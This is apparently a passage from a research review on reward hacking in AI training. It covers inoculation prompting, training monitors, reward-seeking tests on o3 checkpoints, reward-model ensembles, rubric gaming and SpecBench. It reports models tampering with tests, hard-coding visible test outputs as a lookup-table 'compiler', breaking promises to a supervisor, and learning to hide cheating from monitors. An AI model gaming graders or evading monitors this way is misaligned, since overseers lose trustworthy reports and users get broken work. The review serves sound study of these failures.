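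These experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. In most of them, the model imitated text it had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Given the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, about half the rate for a copy trained on another model's wrong answers. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers.

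Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training prompt was 3.1% with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. Much of that drop may have come from the format, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the markers around it.

Two later papers found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) attached the unwanted behaviour to an invented word at an earlier stage of training. Every tested cue containing the word raised misalignment, and a prompt that negated the cue often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity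 predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity of wording did. A developer who knows the training prompt might use it to search for triggers.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their findings don't overturn Anthropic's result, and they still think inoculation can be worth using. But the drop of 75% to 90% comes from tests without the training prompt, so it provides little evidence of what the model will do when a similar prompt appears. Such prompts could be common for a coding model, because users do tell these models that they only want the tests to pass.

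### Training with and without a monitor

Developers have put much work into closing loopholes during training, because a model that is never rewarded for cheating has no habit of cheating to contain. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had tended to reward hack in early experiments, so its developers deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off network access to the official fixes. They also ran an agent to find remaining exploits, closed the ones it found, and ran it again.

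Qwen3-Coder-Next needs network access to install software and read documentation, so Qwen's developers did not want to remove it altogether. During training, they blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a tool for fetching it, and told the model the reason for the block. After reading records of the model's work, they concluded that this had effectively eliminated the cheating.

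The Qwen team tested a more elaborate defence in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). A monitor read the full record of each attempt, including commands, files and network access, and penalised suspicious steps such as opening the official fix. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The team then compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it on three versions of SWE-bench. The averages were as follows.

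| Result of an attempt | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, in any way | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with no sign of cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with signs of cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The top row is the sum of the other two. A developer who had only the pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored model, because it looks better on that measure. Late in its training, passes without signs of cheating fell sharply while the overall pass rate could still rise. The earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite followed the same pattern.

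An earlier count shows which tricks still worked after the team had closed the known leaks. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, below the average of 60%. Attempts that retrieved existing solutions made up only 4% of the total but passed 72% of the time, so training would tend to reinforce that behavior. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since a model may tamper with tests mainly when it is already failing.

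The comparison has a weakness because the monitor that shaped the training was also used to identify cheating in the results. A trick it missed would count as a clean pass, and an attempt it flagged might still have contained a good solution. The rise in clean passes is too large to dismiss, but the 0.6% covers only the kinds of cheating the monitor could detect. Penalising the visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide it.

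### Does the model learn to please the grader?

A blocker deals with particular exploits, but training might also teach a model the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. This habit is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

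The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double),

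where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The choice of quotation marks makes no difference to how the code runs, so a model has little other reason to switch. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly.

They applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents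 of any kind.

Højmark and colleagues then tested a preference that matters more, whether to be honest or to finish a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Even before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so its honesty seems to have depended on believing that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model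 could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to follow a grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they cheated on coding tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference for one coding style shifted the behaviour of the model based on gpt-oss-120b by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The shift for the model based on Kimi K2.5 was only 15 points, up from 2 for the original.

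The evidence about training over time comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, perhaps because the models recalled the documents less often there. If the finding holds more widely, closing loopholes will not be enough, and adding more training tasks may not help either. On every task where the grader is right, a model whose only goal is the grader's approval earns the same reward as one whose goal is to do what people want, so the reward does not favor the second model.

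## Scoring on several metrics at once: from incentive theory to reward-model ensembles

If a model can learn to exploit one grader, a developer might score it with several and hope that no single trick works on them all. The economic theory of incentive pay suggests that this works when the metrics have different loopholes, and that the number of metrics matters much less. Experiments on AI graders mostly support this.

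### Paying for several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. Teachers could also game the tests directly. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

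In the model, an agent divides effort among several activities at some personal cost. The principal cannot see the effort, only measurements that depend partly on it and partly on chance. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each point on each measurement. The best rates are those that maximise the joint surplus of the two parties,

value of the work − cost of the effort − ½ r αᵀΣα,

where α lists the rates, Σ describes the random errors in the measurements and r is the agent's aversion to risk. The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other.

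*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk comes from the part of a measure that depends on chance. Distortion is the extent to which the measure steers effort away from what the principal values. Gaming is a problem of distortion, so the rest of this calculation ignores risk (r = 0).

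Let e be the list of efforts, and let its cost be ½|e|², half the sum of their squares. The work is worth b·e to the principal. Metric i equals gᵢ·e and pays aᵢ per point. The agent chooses e to maximise pay minus cost,

Σ aᵢ(gᵢ·e) − ½|e|²,

and the solution is e = Σ aᵢgᵢ. By adjusting the rates, the principal can get any weighted sum of the vectors gᵢ and nothing else. Mathematicians call the set of these sums the span of the metrics. The surplus can be rewritten as

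b·e − ½|e|² = ½|b|² − ½|b − e|²,

so the best contract picks the point in the span that lies closest to b. That point is the projection of b onto the span, and the surplus is half its squared length. With a single metric, the principal gets a share cos²θ of the best possible surplus, where θ is the angle between b and g.

Adding a metric either enlarges the span or leaves it unchanged. If the principal chooses the best rates, the new metric never does harm, because the principal can set its rate to zero. But it helps only if it brings the span closer to b.

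### A worked example

Suppose a teacher can do three things: teach basic skills, teach reasoning, or leak exam answers. The school values the first two equally and the third not at all, so b = (1, 1, 0). If the school could pay for teaching directly, the teacher would put one unit of effort into each kind of teaching. The value would be 2 and the cost 1, leaving a surplus of 1, the highest possible.

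The school has only a basic-skills exam, and leaked answers raise its marks as much as teaching does. This metric is (1, 0, 1). When paid *a* per point, the teacher puts effort *a* into teaching basic skills and *a* into leaking answers. The work is worth *a* and costs *a*², so the surplus is *a* − *a*². The surplus peaks at 1/4 when *a* = 1/2 and falls back to zero when *a* = 1.

The school could add essays on reasoning, written under supervision so that leaks cannot affect them, or a reasoning exam that leaks through the same channel as the first exam. If both exams leak and are rewarded at the same rate a, the efforts are (a, a, 2a) and the surplus is 2a − 3a², which reaches its maximum of 1/3 at a = 1/3.

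| What the school measures | Best rates | Basic skills | Reasoning | Leaking | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky exam (1, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Leaky exam and essays (0, 1, 0) | 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Leaky exam and second leaky exam (0, 1, 1) | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both leaky exams and a count of leaks (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The essays and the second leaky exam measure reasoning equally well. Adding the essays triples the surplus, while adding the exam barely improves it and raises the effort spent on leaking from 1/2 to 2/3, because one leak is now rewarded on both exams. Penalizing leaks based on a reliable count solves the problem completely, even though the count doesn't measure teaching.

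The same reasoning applies to a panel of graders who all try to measure the same thing. Suppose each of J metrics counts both kinds of teaching correctly but has one loophole of its own. The best surplus is then 2J/(2J + 1), which is 2/3 with one metric, 4/5 with two and 8/9 with four. If all the metrics have the same loophole, the best surplus stays at 2/3 no matter how many metrics the school adds.

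These results assume that the school knows about the leaks and sets its rates accordingly. A school that doesn't know might pay 1 per point on every metric, which would be right for an honest teacher. The first exam alone then gives a surplus of 0. Adding the essays raises it to 1/2, but adding the second leaky exam lowers it to −1. AI developers are often in this position, since they seldom know all the loopholes in a reward before training starts.

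### Over-optimised reward models

Around 2022, researchers began to measure how far a language model can raise its score from a reward model before that score becomes meaningless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model, in place of human judges, as the true reward and trained other reward models on its verdicts. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the result: optimising against one of these learned models improved the gold score up to a point, after which the gold score fell. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

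The leaky exam produces a similar curve, since a − a² also rises and then falls. The teacher's surplus falls because the loss from wasted effort becomes large, whereas the gold score falls because the answers get worse. In both cases, moderate pressure on a flawed metric gives a better result than strong pressure.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested two cautious ways of combining scores from an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer. One takes the lowest score in the group. The other takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance between members' scores. If only one member overrates an answer, the answer does badly under either rule because the other members give it low scores. But if every member overrates it, even the lowest score is high and there is hardly any variance to penalise.

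Eisenstein and colleagues found this weakness in practice the same year. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every member made some of the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that the same work found ensembles protect better when their members already differ before reward-model training begins than when they differ only in that last stage. This fits the worked example, because models with the same earlier training are likely to share loopholes. Greater variety also costs money, since an ensemble often needs more computing power to train or use, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

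### What four judges are worth

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose J judges have errors of variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

the same as for J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one test with real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges were equally accurate, that would mean an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of them would be worth no more than 1.8.

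Such errors matter more when a model searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a model writes K answers and the judges pick the one they score highest, they overstate its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the judges' average error. This limit assumes that extreme errors are rare and excludes any bias that affects all answers to a question equally. Going from 2 answers to 32 makes the limit 2.2 times as high. Using four independent judges instead of one halves it, but using four judges equivalent to 1.5 independent ones lowers it by only 18%.

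The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab measured the judges' errors against another AI judge, whose mistakes can't be distinguished from mistakes shared by the whole panel. The choice of this reference judge mattered a great deal, since two candidates agreed moderately on mathematics problems (a rank correlation of 0.42) and tended to disagree on open-ended questions (−0.21).

Afrin and Shihab also ran a test with an answer key, which avoids this difficulty. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and they tried all 31 combinations of five judges. On the 120 problems kept for the final comparison, choosing answers by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95%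 interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including taking the lowest, clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. The ensemble did more to reduce inflated scores than to find good answers. Since only 3% of the small model's answers were right, the result may not carry over to stronger models.

Checking for disagreement among the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. A developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as an answer key, or strong assumptions about how the judges err.

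### Twenty-six criteria with one loophole

Developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which are checklists that a grader model marks item by item. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. Rubrics might seem to solve the problem of a single crude score, because they provide many separate measures of quality for each question.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

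Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These estimates are conservative because they count only unanimous rejections.

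The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made much the same kinds of mistakes. A third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part requirement, and another fifth went to answers that merely touched on the right topic. Averaging the two graders' scores therefore probably wouldn't cancel out their errors, though this isn't proven, because two graders can make the same kind of mistake on different answers.

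Even with a better grader, the rubric itself had a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of three judges to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they worked without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

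The rubrics contained about 26 items per question, but 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% went to items that checked whether statements were true or penalised unwanted content. Almost every item could therefore be gamed by writing more, which is like adding more leaky exams in the worked example without counting the leaks. The model's answers did become longer during training, and they contained more false claims.

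The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more penalties to see whether the damage disappeared. They also ran each configuration only once, and AI models did all the judging, with or without the rubric. Still, the reversal is large, and the same judges produced both results.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a low-compute way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has probably learned what it can from the rubric. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

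### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

Software tests seem to make a stronger case for using many metrics, because each test has a definite result and a program may face dozens of them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a program that passes all its tests actually works. The benchmark asks AI coding agents to build 30 systems from scratch, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

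Each task comes with a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests, which the agent can run as often as it likes. Each visible test checks one feature. The agent never sees a second set of held-out tests, which combine those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

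Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap varied widely, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the answers, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because its visible score was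 higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when they had to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Dozens of tests had all failed to measure whether the parts shared a common structure.

The gap is a loose measure of gaming, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails at the hardest part will also show a gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may just be difficult, in which case the remedy may be a more capable model rather than a better test.

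Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the visible tests by adding some that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, as the theory predicts for tests without the old loophole. It grew by 25 points on a compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands in tightly connected code, and it hardly changed on several other tasks. Adding a metric with a different loophole seems to help mainly when the agent can do the real work but had no reason to.

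Held-out tests are not always worth adding. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for cheating on shorter programming problems, where agents could write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. An AI judge detected the clear cases very well, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The two studies are compatible because a judge can spot a copied answer by reading a short program, but would find it much harder to see that the parts of a large system don't fit together.

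### Weighting indicators by the cost of faking them

A designer with several imperfect metrics still has to decide how much weight to give each one. The usual statistical method gives the most weight to the metrics that best predicted the outcome in past data, but these may stop predicting it once they are used as targets, as Goodhart warned. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested an alternative in Kenya that also accounts for how hard each metric is to manipulate.

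Lenders in Kenya use mobile-phone data to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limit. Researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, and tested it with 1,557 participants. After observing normal behaviour, they offered randomly chosen participants money to change one habit at a time, such as making more calls in a given week, to measure how easily people could shift each indicator. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The variability of a person's talk time was harder to change than its average.

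Their model of manipulation closely resembles the teacher's choice of effort. A person whose natural behaviour is x faces a scoring rule α + β·x and shifts to

x + C⁻¹β,

where C is a matrix of that person's manipulation costs. An ordinary rule picks the weights β that best fit natural behaviour. The robust rule picks the weights that will fit best after everyone has responded to them. It gives less weight to indicators that are cheap to fake, even if they predict well at first.

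If everyone had the same manipulation costs, gaming would not reduce accuracy, because every score would rise by the same amount, β·C⁻¹β, and the designer could subtract it. Errors arise because some people are better at gaming than others. In Kenya, participants who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier to shift their behaviour.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, simulated an extreme case. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.27 on natural behaviour and 3,961 once people responded to it. The robust rule had an error of 9.2 on natural behaviour but only 1.9 after manipulation. Refitting the ordinary rule after each round of gaming cut its error to 8.4 after two refits and 1.96 after a thousand. With a badly wrong estimate of the costs, the robust rule's error rose to 10.8, still far below the ordinary rule's 3,961 before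 any refitting.

In the real experiment, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income, and varied how much they disclosed about the rule. Disclosing the details made ordinary rules perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and robust rules 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 percentage points). The robust rules therefore had a real advantage, but the estimate was imprecise and much smaller than in the simulation.

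The same principle could guide the weights in a rubric. A stock disclaimer is very easy for a language model to produce, so an item that rewards one should count for little. But the effort each behaviour takes would be harder to measure than in Kenya, because training makes any rewarded behaviour easier for a model to repeat, while sending an extra text takes a person about the same effort each week. A developer would probably have to measure it again as training went on.

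### Dilution and new targets

Long scorecards also have drawbacks. Each metric gets a smaller share of the reward, which weakens the incentive to do well on any one of them, and each new metric is another thing to exploit. In the worked example, some of this dilution occurs when the school adds the second leaky exam: the best rate for the first falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the teacher puts a third less effort into basic skills. When the school adds the supervised essays instead, the first rate does not change. In this model, the dilution comes from the shared loophole rather than from the longer list itself.

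The objection is stronger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model, because activities there compete for the agent's attention. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder works with care. The builder enjoys a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks, so some work gets done even for a fixed wage. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality, because even a small one would draw all the builder's attention to finishing on time. That would change if the homeowner could measure care, but not if the homeowner only added more measures of punctuality.

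A fixed wage has no exact equivalent in this kind of training, which needs differences in score, but stopping early comes closest. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could try something similar by using heavy reinforcement learning only for tasks with reliable checks.

The usual weighted sum also lets an answer make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for the correct dose of a drug and 1 point for each of seven minor items. An answer with the wrong dose and all seven minor items scores 70%, while one with the right dose and three minor items scores 60%. Grouping items so that they earn credit only when all of them are met can prevent this. The grader should still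 mark each item separately, and a program should combine the marks, because the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs was accepting a compound requirement when only part of it was met.

Adding metrics can also make them harder to check. Niehaus and others (2013), cited by Björkegren and colleagues, studied programmes that use signs of poverty to decide who receives benefits. The same officials apply every indicator. If those officials can be corrupt, adding indicators can make the targeting worse, because it becomes harder to verify whether a household was eligible.

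Some developers now try to repair the rubric instead of adding criteria to it. *RubricArmor* describes how to fix a rubric's defects before training begins. Wang and colleagues warn that when repairs come later, a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric but leaves out a random part at every training step, so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.

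## Hiding and randomising the test: a model of private benchmarks

An evaluator can also make its test harder to prepare for by keeping the tasks secret and choosing at random which ones count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would have to study all of it (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, 2018).

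In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out when this reasoning holds for AI developers. In their model, a secret random test makes a developer train more broadly if the developer knows of more tasks than the evaluator does and cannot tell which ones the evaluator has. The effect can wear off as the developer sees more of the test.

### The evaluation game

A task in this model can be a whole kind of work, such as answering legal questions in Swahili. A developer can therefore game the test without seeing the questions in advance, by training hard on the kinds of work it expects the test to cover and neglecting the rest.

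Let F be the set of all tasks that matter, f(θ) the performance of model θ on task f, and μ(f) the share of real use that task f makes up. The evaluator acts for the public and wants a high value of

U(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ),

which is average performance over everything people use the model for. Neither party knows every task. Large developers build private test suites, so they may know of tasks that the evaluator has never considered, and some tasks may be unknown to both. The developer also does not know exactly which tasks the evaluator has.

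The evaluator moves first and publishes a scoring rule and a method for picking tasks, which may be random. The developer sees both and chooses a model. The evaluator then picks the tasks by that method and posts the score. This game has only one developer, which cares only about the score. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a related game in which several developers compete for places on a leaderboard.

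### What a published test leaves out

If the evaluator announces its tasks, the developer picks the model that scores best on them, regardless of how it performs on others. Truong and colleagues prove that for any published, fixed test there is some set of tasks and weights for which the public gets less than it could. The proof starts with a model that does not get the top score on the test. If people also need another task, and this model is good enough at it to be the best choice overall, the developer will still release a model that tops the test.

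The theorem proves only that a fixed test can fail. Such a test may work well if the skills it rewards carry over to other tasks. But some omissions are large. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act and found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research.

### Drawing one task at random

Truong and colleagues' simplest remedy is for the evaluator to keep its list secret, draw one task from it at random and score the model on that task alone. Let p(f) be the developer's estimate of the chance that task f comes up. The score it expects is then

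V(θ) = Σ p(f) f(θ),

so every task that it thinks might come up affects its choice of model. If p is the same as μ, then V is the same as U, and the developer does exactly what the public wants.

Otherwise the public loses something, but there is a limit to how much. Let θ* be the best model for the public and θ′ the one the developer chooses. Since V(θ′) is at least as high as V(θ*),

U(θ*) − U(θ′) ≤ Σ (μ(f) − p(f)) (f(θ*) − f(θ′)).

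Let B be the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The distance between p and μ is measured by total variation, TV(μ, p) = ½ Σ |μ(f) − p(f)|, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 4B · TV(μ, p). The inequality above gives a bound of 2B · TV(μ, p), so theirs is twice as large as necessary.

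Suppose four tasks matter equally and the evaluator knows of two. The developer divides a fixed amount of training among the tasks, and its score on each is the square root of the share of training that task gets, so returns diminish. Its best plan is to make each task's share proportional to the square of the probability that the task is tested.

| What the developer faces | Share spent on each of the evaluator's two tasks | Share spent on each of the other two | Average score on all four |
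|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | 50% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Secret test, all four tasks seem equally likely | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Secret test, the evaluator's two tasks seem twice as likely as the others | 40% | 10% | 0.47 |

A rough guess at the evaluator's list causes little loss here. With the beliefs in the last row, the total variation distance is 1/6 and B is 1, so Truong and colleagues' theorem allows a loss of up to 0.67, but the actual loss is 0.026.

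But the evaluator can only draw tasks it knows. In the second row, the developer spends half its training on two tasks that will never come up, because it wrongly thinks they might. The public benefits because the developer overestimates the evaluator. If the developer worked out the real list of tasks, it would train as if the evaluator had published the list.

Keeping the tasks secret matters more here than choosing them at random. In a single round, scoring the model on the whole secret list would give the developer the same incentive, because the expected score would be the same. Drawing only some of the tasks helps when the evaluator has to test again and wants to reveal as little of the list as possible.

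Secrecy can also backfire when the developer knows less than the evaluator. If a small company had thought of only one of the four tasks, it would train only on that task and average 0.25. If the test were published, the company would learn about a second task from the list and average 0.35.

### What repeated testing gives away

A score from one task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages k tasks from its list of N, the variance of the score is

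(σ²/k) · (N − k)/(N − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the model's results across the list. For a long list, this is close to σ²/k. If results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the published score has a standard deviation of 20 points with one task, 6.3 with ten and 2.8 with 50.

But the developer learns which tasks it faced, and after t rounds it has seen m = kt of them. Truong and colleagues assume that it knows every task in F and starts with the right belief, μ, held as firmly as if it rested on |F| earlier observations (|F| is the number of tasks in F). If q(f) is the share of draws so far in which task f came up, the updated belief is

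p(f) = (|F| μ(f) + m q(f)) / (|F| + m).

This differs from μ by at most m/(m + |F|), so the loss is at most 4Bm/(m + |F|). With 1,000 tasks, this limit on the loss rises as follows.

| Rounds | Ten tasks per round | 50 tasks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04B | 0.19B |
| 5 | 0.19B | 0.80B |
| 10 | 0.36B | 1.33B |
| 34 | 1.01B | 2.52B |

The loss can never exceed B, so the limit is useless once m passes a third of |F|. On a weekly leaderboard, that would happen after nearly eight months with ten tasks per round and in the seventh week with 50. With 2B in place of 4B, it would take 100 weeks with ten tasks and 20 weeks with 50. Drawing 50 tasks instead of ten cuts the variance to a fifth but reveals the list five times as fast.

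These figures are upper bounds, and the real loss may be far lower. The developer's knowledge of the test does harm only to the extent that the evaluator's tasks are unrepresentative. If the evaluator draws each task roughly in proportion to how much it matters to the public, q approaches μ, and the developer can learn the whole list and still train as the public wants.

### Adding new tasks

Truong and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep correcting its list. In each round it finds a neglected area, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and shifts a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks in and around that area. It could find the gaps through users' reports of failures, or by auditing which languages and kinds of reasoning the test covers. Updating the questions every month, as the benchmark LiveBench does, makes memorised answers less useful, but a developer can still train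 for the topics if they stay the same.

Correction moves the test closer to what matters. It also makes the developer's old observations go out of date, so m levels off at about k/ρ. If the evaluator replaces 10% of the weight in each round and draws ten tasks, m settles at 100, which keeps the limit at 0.36B. With 50 tasks, m settles at 500 and the limit stays above B. The evaluator would have to replace more than 15% per round to bring the limit below B.

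This remedy assumes that the evaluator knows all the tasks that matter, but not knowing them was part of the original problem. Truong and colleagues call finding and correcting the gaps their most demanding requirement. They note that HELM, a Stanford project that runs models on many benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

To test the theory, they used data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. From the answers of 48 AI models, they estimated how much each question draws on eight underlying skills. They used these estimates to build a pool of 400 tasks, in which the evaluator knew only the 90 that needed none of four hidden skills. They then simulated a developer dividing a fixed capacity among the eight skills, rather than training a real model.

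In a single round, a developer aware of all eight skills came close to the best possible result under the random test if it had enough practice tasks. Under the published test it fell short, however many tasks the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction, the loss peaked and then fell.

However, all the losses that Truong and colleagues plot over time stay below 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 32 tasks per round. The theoretical limit for 32 tasks and 10% correction was about 0.4. The experiment confirms the direction of the effects, but it gives little reason to fear leaks when a developer starts with the right beliefs.

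Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks to draw when noise and lost performance count equally. In two settings it gave about 10 and 12 tasks, but in simulations the combined penalty from both was lowest at 3 and 34. The second miss mattered little because the penalty hardly changed over a wide range of task counts. The formula is a rough guide at best.

### Contracts with hidden weights

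Ederer and colleagues study a worker who doesn't know how much each measure of performance will count towards pay. They give several examples of gaming open formulas, including law schools that cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score used in a well-known ranking.

In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. One takes the worker λ times as much effort as the other, and only the worker knows which. If the employer pays known, fixed rates for measured performance on each task, it cannot get every worker to do both, even by offering a choice of contracts. A contract that makes someone willing to do both tasks must pay λ times as much for the one they find harder. But a worker who finds that task easy will choose the same contract and do only that task.

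Suppose the employer instead commits to a coin toss that decides, after the work, which task earns a bonus at rate β. A worker who neglects one task now risks losing most of the bonus. Let r measure the worker's dislike of risk. As long as the worker does some of each task, effort on the easier one exceeds effort on the harder one by

(ln λ) / (rβ).

With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a worker with r = 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With r = 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. When r is below about 0.4, the worker puts no effort into the harder task.

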